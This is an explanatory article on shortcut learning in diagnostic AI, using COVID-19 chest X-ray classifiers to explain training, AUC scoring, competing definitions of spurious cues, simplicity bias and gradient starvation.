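# Lazy AI in medicine: diagnostic models that take shortcuts

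## How a diagnostic classifier is trained and scored

In 2021 researchers at the University of Washington reported that AI models built to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays relied largely on text markers, patient positioning and other signs of where an image came from. On images from other hospitals, the models lost about half their performance, according to the university's Allen School (2021). The press called this "lazy AI", but the technical name is shortcut learning. It happens when a model uses a cue that predicts the diagnosis in its training data but is not evidence of the disease.

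The models in question are classifiers: programs that take in an image and return a probability that the patient has a given disease.

### What a chest X-ray shows

To make a chest X-ray, a technologist sends a short burst of radiation through the patient onto a detector. Bone absorbs much of the radiation and looks white, soft tissue looks grey, and air looks black, so healthy lungs appear dark between pale ribs. Chest X-rays are fast and cheap, but they can miss disease. According to *Chest X-ray* (2024), a patient guide reviewed by two American radiology societies, small cancers may not show up, and a blood clot in the lung never does.

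The picture also shows things unrelated to the lungs. A technologist usually adds a laterality marker, a letter or token that identifies the left or right side of the body. If patients can stand, they normally face the detector, so the beam enters through the back (a posteroanterior or PA view). For patients too ill to stand, staff often bring a portable machine to the bed, and the beam enters through the front of the chest (an anteroposterior or AP view). The shoulders, heart and diaphragm look somewhat different in the two views.

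In a patient with suspected COVID-19, a radiologist looks mainly for three changes in the lungs. *Chest X-ray findings in a large cohort of 1117 patients with SARS-CoV-2* (Vespro, Andrisani and colleagues, 2020) takes its definitions of them from a standard glossary. Ground-glass opacity is a hazy whitening that may blur the blood vessels. Consolidation is a denser, even whitening that hides the vessels and the airway walls. A reticular pattern is a net-like set of many fine lines. In the study, about 80% of infected patients at four Italian hospitals had at least one of these changes on their first X-ray. Of those abnormal X-rays, 66% showed ground-glass opacity, 45% a reticular pattern and 24% consolidation, often in combination. The changes usually affected both lungs and were most common near the outer edge and in the middle and lower zones.

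Two figures describe how well a person can diagnose COVID-19 from these signs, as they do for any diagnostic test. Sensitivity is the share of infected patients whom the test flags, and specificity is the share of uninfected patients whom it clears. In *Diagnostic performance of chest radiography in high COVID-19 prevalence setting* (2021), Flor, Saggiante and colleagues gave the X-rays of 680 emergency patients in Milan to a radiologist with more than 20 years of experience. The radiologist, who knew the patients' symptoms but not their laboratory results, reached a sensitivity of 79% and a specificity of 81%. Two trainees reading together reached 75% and 58%. Cochrane's 2022 review, *How accurate is chest imaging for diagnosing COVID-19?*, pooled 17 X-ray studies and found lower figures than the radiologist's, about 73% for both, though results varied widely between studies.

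The results of reading chest X-rays depend a lot on how strict the reader is. In *A Characteristic Chest Radiographic Pattern in the Setting of the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2020), readers counted an X-ray as positive only if it showed one typical pattern, with patches or bands of whitening at the edges of the middle and lower lungs. Only 31 of 200 infected patients (15.5%) had this pattern, but so did only 6 of 176 uninfected patients, which makes it strong evidence of infection when present.

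Among the 64 patients in *Frequency and Distribution of Chest Radiographic Findings in Patients Positive for COVID-19* (2020), the X-ray changes peaked 10 to 12 days after symptoms began. The review *Diagnostic imaging in COVID-19 pneumonia* explains that earlier, the haze may be too thin to show up, or it may sit behind the diaphragm or the structures in the middle of the chest.

### Where the labels come from

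A classifier learns from images that each come with the right answer, called a label. Many infected patients have a normal X-ray, so a radiologist's reading of the image would be a poor source of labels for infection. Research groups instead used RT-PCR (reverse-transcription polymerase chain reaction), the test doctors used for a formal diagnosis. A laboratory converts any viral RNA in a nose or throat swab to DNA, then copies the DNA until there is enough to detect. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020), the preprint of the University of Washington study, used one Spanish collection whose COVID-19 labels came solely from RT-PCR or antibody tests.

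X-ray classifiers were appealing because the laboratory test, RT-PCR, took at least a day and some hospitals lacked test kits. Doctors also hoped that an image might catch infections that a swab had missed.

Swabs missed some infections. In Milan, 12 of the 547 patients with confirmed infections tested negative at least once before they tested positive. Flor and colleagues also reviewed 25 patients whose X-rays had typical changes but whose swabs were negative. Using antibody tests, CT scans and clinical findings, they judged 7 highly likely to have had COVID-19 and 17 to be probable cases, which left one clear false alarm. An image that shows the disease can therefore be labelled negative. It is more common for an image labelled positive to show no disease. Of the 547 infected patients, 115 had no visible changes on their first X-ray, and a training set built from such patients would label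 all 115 images "COVID-19".

### Training, step by step

DeGrave and his co-authors copied the methods of other groups' published COVID-19 models, so their procedure is reasonably representative of how people built such classifiers in 2020.

They began with images, each with a label *y* that was 1 for a patient with COVID-19 and 0 for a patient without it. They fed each image into a convolutional neural network with a widely used design called DenseNet-121. The network uses filters, which are small grids of adjustable numbers called weights. It slides each filter across the image and computes how closely the patch at each position matches the filter's pattern. The first filters respond to simple features such as edges. Later layers apply new filters to the results of earlier ones, so they respond to larger and more complicated shapes. The filters cover the whole image, including margins and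 lettering, because the labels don't mark where the lungs are.

The team started with a network whose filters were already trained on ImageNet, a large database of ordinary photographs. They replaced the network's last layer with a layer that had 15 outputs, one for COVID-19 and 14 for other chest findings.

The last layer combines everything the filters have picked up into one number per disease. For COVID-19 that number is the log odds, the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the predicted probability of disease. To go back from log odds *z* to a probability, one computes

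*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)).

Log odds of 0 correspond to a probability of 0.5. Log odds of 2 give 1/(1 + 0.135), or about 0.88, and log odds of −3 give 1/(1 + 20.1), or about 0.05. A rise of 5, from −3 to 2, can therefore change a patient's result from "almost certainly healthy" to "probably sick". The same rise starting from 2 increases the probability only from 0.88 to 0.999. Researchers who alter an image and measure the effect on a model often report the change in log odds, because even a large shift in the model's output may barely change a probability that is already near 0 or 1.

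Next comes the loss, a number that measures how wrong a prediction is. The team used binary cross-entropy, which for one image and one disease is

*L* = −[*y* ln *p* + (1 − *y*) ln(1 − *p*)].

For a patient with COVID-19, only the first term counts, and the loss is −ln *p*. The loss is about 0.1 for a prediction of 0.9, 0.7 for a prediction of 0.5, and 4.6 for a prediction of 0.01, which is confident and wrong. For a patient without the disease, the loss is −ln(1 − *p*), so predictions of 0.1, 0.5, and 0.99 give the same three losses.

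The training program then works out, for every weight in the network, whether a slightly larger or smaller value would have reduced the loss, and it shifts the weight a little in the helpful direction:

new weight = old weight − *η* × (∂*L*/∂weight).

The fraction is the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with that weight, and *η* is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. DeGrave and his co-authors processed 16 images at a time, began with a learning rate of 0.01, divided it by ten every five passes through the data, and stopped after 30 passes. Training one model took about five hours. Training involves chance, for example in the order of the images, so the same instructions can produce noticeably different models. Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* reports that the team trained and audited hundreds of models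 to account for this variation.

The loss depends only on the label and the predicted probability, so two networks that output the same probabilities have the same loss, whether they relied on the lungs or on something else in the image. The derivative of the loss with respect to the log odds is *p* − *y*, the prediction minus the label. If the model gives a sick patient a probability of 0.1, the derivative is −0.9, and training strengthens whatever in the network would have raised the log odds for that image. That could be a filter that responds to haze at the edge of the lung or one that responds to a letter in the corner. The team also used weight decay, which pulls all the weights towards zero but does not distinguish medical evidence from other features of the image.

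### Scoring the result

Developers of diagnostic models most often report the AUC, which is easier to interpret than the loss. The AUC is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen sick patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and ranking every sick patient above every healthy one gives 1.0.

Suppose a classifier gives three sick patients scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three healthy patients scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. There are nine ways to pair a sick patient with a healthy one:

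| | Healthy: 0.6 | Healthy: 0.3 | Healthy: 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sick: 0.9** | correct order | correct order | correct order |
| **Sick: 0.7** | correct order | correct order | correct order |
| **Sick: 0.4** | wrong order | correct order | correct order |

Eight of the nine pairs are in the correct order, so the AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89. (A tied pair would count as half.) AUC stands for "area under the curve" because it equals the area under the curve of sensitivity plotted against the false-alarm rate at every possible cut-off.

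The AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Dividing all six scores by ten would leave it at 0.89, but a doctor who treated anything above 0.5 as positive would then miss all three sick patients. For that reason, papers usually report sensitivity and specificity at a chosen cut-off alongside the AUC. The classifier *DeepCOVID-XR*, for instance, had an AUC of 0.88 on 300 test images, with a sensitivity of 71% and a specificity of 92%. Its accuracy, the share of all images it classified correctly, was 82%, compared with 76% to 81% for five experienced chest radiologists who read the same images. Those are good results, but the AUC, like the loss, is calculated only from scores and labels, so a model that had learned to recognise hospitals could get the same AUC wherever the hospital happened to predict the disease.

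The score therefore depends heavily on which images the developers use for the test. They never score a model on the images it trained on, since it may have memorised them. DeGrave and his co-authors divided each collection of X-rays into three parts: one for training, a small validation set for picking the best of the 30 passes, and a test set kept back until the end. They put all of a patient's images in the same part, so that the model was never tested on a patient whose X-rays it had trained on.

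An internal test uses held-out cases, which are new to the model but come from the same hospitals, repositories or machines as the training data. An external test uses cases from sources the model was not trained on. The generalization gap is the drop in performance from the internal test to the external one. If a model has an AUC of 0.95 on the internal test and 0.75 on the external one, the gap is 0.20. Since guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, the model has lost 0.20 of its 0.45 advantage over chance, or about 44%.

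An internal test cannot expose a model's reliance on cues specific to the image source, because the test images contain the same cues. If one hospital's markers correlate with COVID-19 in the training set, they also correlate with it in the held-out set. That correlation may not hold in an external test, so researchers suspect a shortcut when a model performs much worse there than on the internal test.

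A different score at another hospital does not prove that a classifier uses a shortcut, because the patients may differ too. The expert radiologist in Milan, looking for the same signs in the same kind of image, caught 83% of infections among patients ill enough to be admitted to hospital but only 49% among those who were not. Specificity was 63% in the first group and 88% in the second. A classifier that relied only on the state of the lungs could also score differently at a hospital with milder cases, or at one where the labels meant something slightly different.

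## What counts as a shortcut, and what calling AI lazy means

When a classifier scores worse at a new hospital, the cause may be a shortcut or a different mix of patients. A classifier can also score just as well at a new hospital without using the lungs in the image. Whether that counts as a shortcut depends on the definition, and researchers don't agree on one.

### Failing elsewhere, or relying on the wrong evidence

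*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails under harder conditions, such as real-world use.

As an illustration, they trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new images with the same arrangement, but no better than guessing when the shapes were in other positions, because it had learned to classify them by position. At least three rules fit the original images, based on shape, position, or the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), so an internal test, which uses images with the same arrangement, cannot show which rule the network learned.

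Geirhos and his co-authors sort decision rules by the tests they pass. Some rules fail even on the training images. An overfitted rule works on the training images but fails the internal test. A shortcut passes the internal test but fails on data that differ systematically from the training data. The intended solution, here the rule based on shape, passes all of these tests.

Other researchers define a shortcut by the evidence a model relies on, regardless of how well the model scores. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) defines a correlation as spurious when it links the right answer to a feature that isn't relevant to solving the task in the intended way. A model takes a shortcut when it bases its decisions on such a correlation. This definition fits radiologists' concerns well. For example, *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest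 Radiographs* describes shortcuts as "unintended, nonpathologic predictors", such as text on the image or the patient's position.

The same idea underlies a family of training methods in which people mark the parts of each input that are core evidence, and training penalises the model for relying on the rest. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (2025) traces these methods to a 2017 paper by Ross and colleagues, whose slogan was "right for the right reasons".

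For a marker that one hospital uses and others do not, both definitions give the same verdict. They disagree about cues that work everywhere.

### Age and sex

DeGrave told the Allen School that a system might, for example, judge from an X-ray that a patient is elderly and infer that COVID-19 is more likely, because the disease is more common in older people. He said this shortcut is "not wrong per se", but that doctors would not expect it and could not see it happening.

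A patient's sex could work the same way. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise sex from chest X-rays at new hospitals as well as at familiar ones. If infection is more common in one sex at both kinds of hospital, a model that uses sex will do better than chance on the external test too. They therefore warn that shortcuts may not harm performance at new hospitals. Under the definition by performance, something that never harms performance anywhere could not be a shortcut.

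Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 60% of infected patients and 30% of uninfected patients at every hospital are over 65. A classifier that has learned only to recognise old age gives everyone over 65 the same high score and everyone else the same low score. In a random pair of an infected and an uninfected patient, the infected patient scores higher 42% of the time (0.6 × 0.7). The two tie 46% of the time, and ties count half, so the AUC is 0.42 + 0.23 = 0.65. The AUC is the same at every hospital, so the generalization gap is zero. But among patients over 65, the AUC is only 0.5 because they all get the same score.

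Age counts as a shortcut here mainly because it misleads the doctor. The university team told GeekWire, a technology news site, in an email that doctors already know a patient's history when they order an X-ray and expect the image to add something. If the model only repeats what they knew, they may count the same fact twice. In the invented example, suppose a doctor thinks a patient has a 20% chance of infection before considering age, which is odds of 1 to 4. The patient is over 65, which is twice as common among infected patients, so the odds double to 1 to 2, or 33%. If the classifier then flags the X-ray and the doctor treats the flag as new evidence of the same strength, the doctor doubles the odds again to 1 to 1, or 50%, although the X-ray has added nothing.

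There is also a good case against calling reliance on age a shortcut, since age carries real information about risk and doctors use it themselves. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves, for the regression models it studies, that relying on a spurious feature can improve predictions on data like the training data. Geirhos and his co-authors point out that people may want medical models to outperform humans, so a model that departs from a radiologist's method is not necessarily flawed.

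A recent formal definition would clear the age cue entirely. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026), a paper on software that chooses between algorithms, splits a model's input into core features *c* and spurious features *s*. With *y* as the correct answer, *s* is spurious if

- in training, P(*y* | *c*, *s*) differs from P(*y* | *c*), and
- in deployment, P(*y* | *c*, *s*) equals P(*y* | *c*).

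A spurious feature adds information beyond the core features during training, but not once the model is in use. If the core feature *c* is the state of the lungs and the other feature *s* is age, age adds information in both settings, so it isn't spurious.

Much of this disagreement goes away once developers state the task precisely. *Navigating Shortcuts* illustrates this with a standard test in which a model must tell waterbirds from landbirds. The water in the background is a spurious cue if the task is to classify the birds by their bodies, but if the task is to classify them by habitat, the water is relevant and the bodies are spurious. Similarly, an infection-risk calculator may use age, though it would do better to take it from the patient's record than to guess it from an image. But a model that developers offer for assessing the lungs should not use age, which is a shortcut for that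 task even if the model does well on every external test.

The survey also distinguishes correlations that exist in the world, such as the link between age and COVID-19 in DeGrave's example, from those that arise when people collect data, such as a style of lettering that appears only on infected patients' images. An external test is more likely to expose the second kind.

### What researchers mean by "spurious"

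In statistics, a correlation between two things is spurious when neither causes the other. Machine-learning researchers seldom use the word that way. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024; journal version 2026) examines 287 papers to see what researchers objected to in the correlations they called spurious.

One of Bell and Wang's examples is a pneumonia classifier that Zech and colleagues studied in 2018. The model had learned to detect a metal token that technicians place on the patient before taking the X-ray. Technicians at different hospitals put the token in slightly different positions, so its position indicated the hospital, and pneumonia rates differed between hospitals. The table shows how the reasons Bell and Wang counted apply to this token.

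| Reason for objecting | Objection to the metal token | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Generalizability | The model may fail on patients from other hospitals | 126 (44%) |
| Relevance | The token is not part of the task of finding pneumonia | 104 (36%) |
| Harmfulness | A wrong diagnosis could harm a patient | 80 (28%) |
| Human-likeness | A doctor would not diagnose pneumonia this way | 53 (18%) |
| Causation | The token and pneumonia have no causal link | 12 (4%) |

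Some papers gave several reasons, so the percentages add up to more than 100. Causation, the textbook reason, was the least common. Requiring causation would also rule out some useful correlations. For example, the phase of the moon affects both the tides and the brightness of the night, so a high tide can help predict how bright the night will be even though it doesn't cause the brightness.

Researchers most often call a correlation spurious because it fails to hold in new data, but Bell and Wang point out that this standard is incomplete. No correlation can hold in every possible dataset, so requiring that would make every correlation spurious. Researchers must have particular new conditions in mind, but they rarely say which. For an X-ray model, the new data might come from the next town, another country, or the same hospital after it buys a new machine, and a cue could be reliable in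 one of these settings but not another.

Relevance is an imperfect test too, because someone has to decide what is relevant. A metal token is easy to judge, but a faint pattern inside the lungs that no radiologist has described could be a trace of the X-ray machine or a real sign of disease that people have missed. Geirhos and his co-authors concede that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder", and that people usually can't define it exactly for complex problems.

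### A hospital tag that never stops predicting disease

A hypothetical case more extreme than the age example shows the difference between the definitions more clearly. If every hospital always sent patients with suspected COVID-19 to a ward where the X-ray machine printed a particular tag on the image, a classifier that read only the tag would do well in every external test.

The tag is not spurious by the standard of *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, because it still adds information after deployment. Whether the rule is a shortcut under the definition by performance depends on which tests count. If only real patients count, the rule never fails. But Geirhos and his co-authors also recommend tests on images altered so that two cues conflict, such as a picture with the shape of one object and the texture of another. The rule would fail a test like this, because the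 classifier would call a healthy patient infected if someone pasted the tag onto the patient's X-ray.

*Navigating Shortcuts* holds that the strength of a correlation should not decide whether it is spurious, and that even a perfect correlation can be spurious. The tag is irrelevant to the state of the lungs, so a model that relies on it is taking a shortcut.

Two other papers also look at what happens when cues conflict. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) studies robots that follow spoken or written instructions. In training, each instruction appears with its own irrelevant visual cue. For the test, the researchers swap the cues and report the percentage of trials in which the robot takes the shortcut by attempting the task that matches the cue. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) defines a shortcut by comparing two features, based on how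 a model handles examples where they disagree. To apply either approach to the tag, a researcher would need X-rays of healthy patients with the tag and of infected patients without it.

The thought experiment supports the definition by evidence. In it, the tag exists because staff already suspected COVID-19 when they chose the ward. The classifier could have an excellent AUC at every hospital and still be useless for diagnosis, because it would only reflect that suspicion and would miss any infected patient whom nobody had suspected.

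For a diagnostic model, then, a poor external result is better treated as evidence of a shortcut than as part of its definition. Geirhos and his co-authors come close to this view. Despite their definition, they write that generalization is not in itself part of shortcut learning, and that people usually discover shortcut learning when a model fails to generalize as intended.

### Related terms

*Navigating Shortcuts* criticizes researchers for using several related terms loosely, often as synonyms for "shortcut". The differences matter in medicine because the terms describe problems that need different remedies.

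Confounding is a property of the data a model learns from, while a shortcut is something the model does. Strictly, a confounder is a common cause that makes two things correlate although neither causes the other. In many COVID-19 training sets, all the infected patients' images came from one source and all the uninfected patients' from another, so the source determined both the label and the look of the image, such as the style of its lettering. When a cue and the diagnosis always occur together, the confounding is perfect (DeGrave and his co-authors call it "worst-case confounding"), and the data offer no way to tell the cue from the disease. A model trained on such data could still happen to learn the signs in the lungs, in which case the data would be confounded but the model would not be taking a shortcut.

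An overfitted model has learned details that are true only of its training images. For instance, it might recognise one infected woman by the outline of her pacemaker. That outline doesn't help the model diagnose new patients, so the internal test reveals the overfitting. A shortcut, in contrast, can help on thousands of new images from the same source.

Data leakage occurs when developers prepare their data badly and let information into the training or test images that would be missing in real use. Suppose the hospital had X-rayed the woman with the pacemaker twice, and the developers had put one image in the training set and the other in the test set. The model would get credit for recognising her. Leaked information can also be a shortcut. If a radiologist draws an arrow on an image after finding pneumonia, a model may learn that arrows mean pneumonia, but a new patient's X-ray will not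 have an arrow.

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is later used on. A shortcut is one possible reason why this difference hurts a model, but performance can drop without one, just as the expert radiologist in Milan missed more infections among patients who were not ill enough to be admitted. Physics World conflates these ideas when it calls the drop in performance "domain shift" and attributes it to shortcuts.

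Clever Hans was a horse who seemed to understand human language. Investigators found that he was responding to his questioners' subtle facial expressions and could not answer when he couldn't see their faces. Researchers now use "Clever Hans effect" for a model that gets the right answers from unintended cues. The term is nearly a synonym for shortcut learning, but it puts more emphasis on the observers, who credit the animal or model with an ability it doesn't have. The pneumonia classifier that detected metal tokens is a medical example, since its scores made it seem competent at reading chest X-rays.

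### Where "lazy" came from

The word "lazy" comes from GeekWire's 2021 article about the COVID-19 study, and the article attributes it to DeGrave, Janizek and Lee. The university's announcement doesn't use the word, but it compares the models to humans, who also look for shortcuts. In their email to GeekWire, the researchers said more specifically that models aren't trained to look for the patterns that doctors use, so they use whatever improves their accuracy.

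That explanation is sound, but "lazy" is a poor summary of it. A lazy person knows a better way to do a job and avoids it to save effort. A network like DenseNet-121 performs the same calculations on every image of a given size, whether its filters respond to haze or to lettering, so using the lettering saves no computation. Nobody instructed the network to use the lungs, so relying on the lettering doesn't violate an instruction either.

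There is some truth in the word "lazy", because training finds some solutions more readily than others, a tendency known as simplicity bias. Geirhos and his co-authors compare it to the "Principle of Least Effort" in linguistics, the tendency of speakers to shorten words, such as "airplane" to "plane". But which solutions a network finds easily depends on its architecture, training data, loss function and the method that adjusts its weights, all of which developers choose.

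Their comparison with an imaginary student, Bob, fits better. Bob learns a whole history chapter by rote and does well on a multiple-choice exam that asks how many elephants Hannibal had, while Alice, who tried to understand the subject, struggles. Bob worked hard, and the fault lies with an exam that rewards memorising.

Human comparisons can also lead observers to expect too much of a model. Geirhos and his co-authors describe rats that found their way through a maze by smelling the paint. The rats had seemed to be telling subtle colours apart, which was surprising because rats have poor colour vision. Psychologists have long warned against explaining animal behaviour by human-like mental processes when a simpler explanation will do, and Geirhos and his co-authors recommend the same caution with neural networks. The popular version of their paper in The Gradient is nonetheless titled *Shortcuts: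 How Neural Networks Love to Cheat*, although cheating, like laziness, requires knowing what one was supposed to do.

In *It's time to accept AI will never think like a human*, the MIT researcher Kate Darling opens with the example of COVID-19 tools and argues that there is no point in getting frustrated when AI doesn't do what people expect. Frustration with the model is misplaced, but the people who build a diagnostic tool can still change what it learns. Calling a model lazy wrongly suggests that the fix is more effort, perhaps through a larger network or longer training. Janizek told Physics World that changing the architecture of the COVID-19 models had made little difference, while changing the data and collecting better data had made a large one.

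## Why training favours a shortcut over signs of disease

Training adjusts a network only to fit the labels. In a badly assembled dataset, the source of an image can predict those labels better than the state of the lungs does, so data can matter more than architecture.

### A thousand X-rays and two cues

Suppose developers collect 500 X-rays of infected patients from hospital A and 500 X-rays of uninfected patients from hospital B, and the two hospitals use different lettering for their markers. The lungs offer another cue. Haze appears in 400 of the infected patients, but also in 100 of the uninfected ones, who have other illnesses, so the lung cue is right 80% of the time in each group. (All these numbers are invented.)

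A network could learn to classify images by the lettering (the source rule) or by the haze (the lung rule). On the training images, the source rule makes no errors and the lung rule makes 200. On an internal test, the source rule would have a perfect AUC of 1.0 and the lung rule an AUC of 0.80.

At a new hospital whose images all look like those from B, the source rule labels everyone uninfected, so it misses every sick patient. Its AUC is 0.5 because everyone gets the same score. The lung rule still finds 80% of the sick patients, with an AUC of 0.80. Developers who chose the model with the better internal score would have chosen the source rule, which is useless at this hospital.

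Now suppose 5% of each group comes from the other hospital, so 25 infected patients are from B and 25 uninfected patients are from A. The source rule misclassifies these 50 patients, while the lung rule still makes 200 errors.

The best possible classifier would combine the cues. If they are independent within each group, so that haze is as common among infected patients at A as among those at B, it can add their contributions to the log odds of infection. A's lettering is 19 times as common among infected patients as among uninfected ones (95% against 5%), so it adds ln 19 = 2.94, and B's lettering subtracts 2.94. Haze is four times as common among infected patients (80% against 20%), so it adds ln 4 = 1.39, and clear lungs subtract 1.39. The classifier would therefore give an infected patient from B with haze log odds of 1.39 − 2.94 = −1.55, which is about a 17% probability of infection.

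When an image's source and the appearance of the lungs suggest different diagnoses, the source has more influence on the combined classifier's prediction. With a cut-off of 0.5, the classifier therefore makes the same decisions as a rule that uses the source alone.

| Rule | Training errors, groups fully separate | Training errors, 5% from the other hospital | Sick patients found at the new hospital |
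|---|---|---|---|
| Source only | 0 | 50 | 0% |
| Lungs only | 200 | 200 | 80% |
| Best combination | 0 | 50 | 0% |

With the 5% exchange, however, the combined classifier retains some information about the lungs. At the new hospital it gives patients with haze a probability of 17% and patients without haze about 1%. Its AUC there is 0.80, and a much lower cut-off would give the same decisions as the lung rule. At the usual cut-off, haze would determine the classifier's decisions only if more than 20% of each group came from the other hospital, because the lettering would then be less accurate than the haze.

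### Why the data cannot resolve perfect confounding

When all the infected patients come from A and all the uninfected patients come from B, disease is perfectly confounded with where the patients came from. Someone who knew nothing about medicine could study all 1,000 images and labels and find no reason to treat haze as the disease and lettering as an accident. The dataset would look the same if the disease caused A's lettering. Only infected patients from B or uninfected patients from A could distinguish these possibilities, and the dataset has neither. Doctors know from outside the data that the lettering is irrelevant.

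More data from the same two hospitals does not help. With 10,000 patients, the source rule would still make no errors, and the lung rule would make about 2,000. A larger sample reduces the influence of chance, but it does not supply the missing combinations of hospital and diagnosis.

Log odds give the same result. With perfect confounding, A's lettering occurs in 100% of infected patients and 0% of uninfected ones, so its ideal weight is infinite. Increasing the weight always reduces the loss a little further, so training keeps increasing it until weight decay prevents further growth or training ends.

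In this example, even an ideal learner would use the source, because it predicts the labels better. Networks can also rely on an easy cue when a harder one predicts at least as well.

### Simplicity bias

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures how simple a cue is by counting the straight pieces in the boundary needed to separate the classes. If all the sick patients had a high value of some measurement and all the healthy patients a low one, a single straight cut would separate them. If sick and healthy patients alternated in five bands along that measurement, separating them would take four cuts.

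In one experiment, they stacked a handwritten digit on top of a photograph. Every 0 was paired with a car and every 1 with a truck, so either half of the image was enough to identify the class. They trained four well-known networks on 50,000 such images, including DenseNet-121, the design that DeGrave and his co-authors used for X-rays. All four reached 100% accuracy. Shuffling the photographs among the test images hardly changed the networks' outputs, but shuffling the digits made the outputs no better than random. The photographs were learnable too, since one of the networks, GoogLeNet, classified cars and trucks with 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone.

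In another experiment, Shah and colleagues trained small networks on lists of numbers in which one simple cue was right 95% of the time and several banded cues were right 100% of the time. Without the simple cue, the networks learned the banded cues and scored 100%. With the simple cue present, they relied on it alone and scored about 95%, even after the researchers searched over four training settings for a better result. The easy cue therefore made the networks perform worse on ordinary internal tests.

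These datasets were artificial, and Shah and colleagues only conjecture that the same happens more widely. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2023), Morwani, Batra and colleagues say that such datasets were used because there was no general definition of a feature. They give a rigorous definition and establish the bias for networks with one hidden layer, which are much smaller than those used for X-rays. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) returned to the images of digits and photographs and found that the networks generally did pick up on the photographs, based on the highest-ranked components in a spectral analysis. That weakens the claim that networks ignore the harder cue entirely, although changing the photographs did not change the answers in the original experiment.

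*A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) reviews evidence that simplicity bias also helps networks do well on new images, since a simple rule is less likely to fit chance patterns in the training set. The bias causes problems when the simplest rule that fits the data is the wrong one.

### Gradient starvation

Networks can fail to learn a harder cue because an easier one removes the errors they would have learned it from. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this gradient starvation, after finding that the most frequent features in a class slow down the learning of rarer ones. *Gradient Starvation*, by Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), developed a fuller theory for networks trained with cross-entropy, the loss that DeGrave and his co-authors used.

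The derivative of the loss, *p* − *y*, shows how starvation works. At the start of training, the network might give an infected patient from hospital A with hazy lungs a 0.5 probability of infection. The derivative is then −0.5, and training strengthens both the lettering filters and the haze filters. Suppose the network learns the lettering sooner, and the lettering alone soon raises the probability to 0.99. Almost no error remains for the haze to correct. The derivative is now −0.01, so training strengthens the haze filters 50 times less than it did at the start.

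Pezeshki and colleagues illustrate the problem using a chess book in which red arrows mark the best moves. A network that learns to follow the arrows makes no errors on the book's games, so training does not push it to learn chess. They consider its failure to also learn chess a bigger problem than its learning the arrows.

They define starvation precisely. If *s*₁ is the strength of the stronger cue and *z*₂* is the trained network's response to the weaker one, the stronger cue starves the weaker when

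d*z*₂* / d(*s*₁²) < 0,

which means that strengthening one cue reduces what the network learns about the other. They prove that this happens when two cues of unequal strength overlap in the training examples. The proof covers very wide networks, which behave almost like linear models during training, so they also ran experiments on ordinary ones.

In one experiment, a network had to tell whether a handwritten digit was below five. The images were coloured, and in training the colour matched the label 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the batch of data. In the test it matched only 10% of the time. Because a quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong, a network that read every digit correctly would have scored 75%. A standard network trained on the coloured images scored 91.1% in training and 23.7% in the test, while a network trained on grey images scored 73.0% in the test.

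This result alone does not prove starvation, because colour predicted the training labels better than shape did. An ideal learner would also have relied on colour, as in the hospital example. A version of the loss that discourages very confident outputs provides better evidence. A network trained with this loss learned the shapes as well as the colour, and its test score rose to 68.4%, so standard training had left much of the available information about shape unused.

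A network can be accurate on average and still often be wrong about the rare cases that break the usual pattern. One network that classified celebrities' hair as blond or dark was right 94.6% of the time on average, but only 40.4% of the time for blond men, who made up just 0.85% of its roughly 162,000 training photographs. The 25 infected patients from hospital B in the invented example are in a similar position, because the source rule misclassifies them and they are too few to change the training much.

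### Predictivity and availability

Shah's experiments compared simple cues with complicated ones, but researchers disagree about what makes a cue simple. *Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) lists several rival definitions, including ones based on straight boundaries, smooth patterns, or how easily a cue can be read from a network before training. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) avoids the dispute by separating a cue's predictivity, which is how often it indicates the right label, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it from the input.

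The researchers generated datasets with two cues and varied the cues' reliability and availability. The core cue was right 90% of the time in every dataset. They made the other cue more available by amplifying it, so that its values in the input covered a wider range. An ideal classifier would also make some use of a less reliable cue, so they calculated how much it would rely on that cue and subtracted this from the network's reliance. The remainder was the network's bias towards the shortcut.

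When both cues were right 90% of the time, networks relied more on the amplified cue. With enough amplification, they relied on it even when it was less predictive than the other cue. This bias toward the amplified cue was larger in deeper networks and small in linear ones.

Using several approximations, Hermann and colleagues derived that a network with one hidden layer depends more on whichever cue has the larger product *a* × *μ*, where *a* is the cue's amplification (how available it is) and *μ* measures how far apart it places the two classes. In their set-up, a cue that is right 80% of the time has a *μ* of 0.84, and one that is right 95% of the time has a *μ* of 1.64. If haze were right 95% of the time and lettering only 80%, the network would still depend more on the lettering if it were more than 1.95 times as available as the haze (1.64/0.84).

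Hermann and colleagues found similar effects in images. They drew a circle and a square, each with a colour that indicated the label. ResNet-18, a standard image network, relied on the circle when it was much larger, even if the square's colour predicted the label better. Networks that classified birds as waterbirds or landbirds also relied on the background more than its predictive value justified. Shrinking the background or removing its colour made the networks better at classifying birds shown against mismatched backgrounds.

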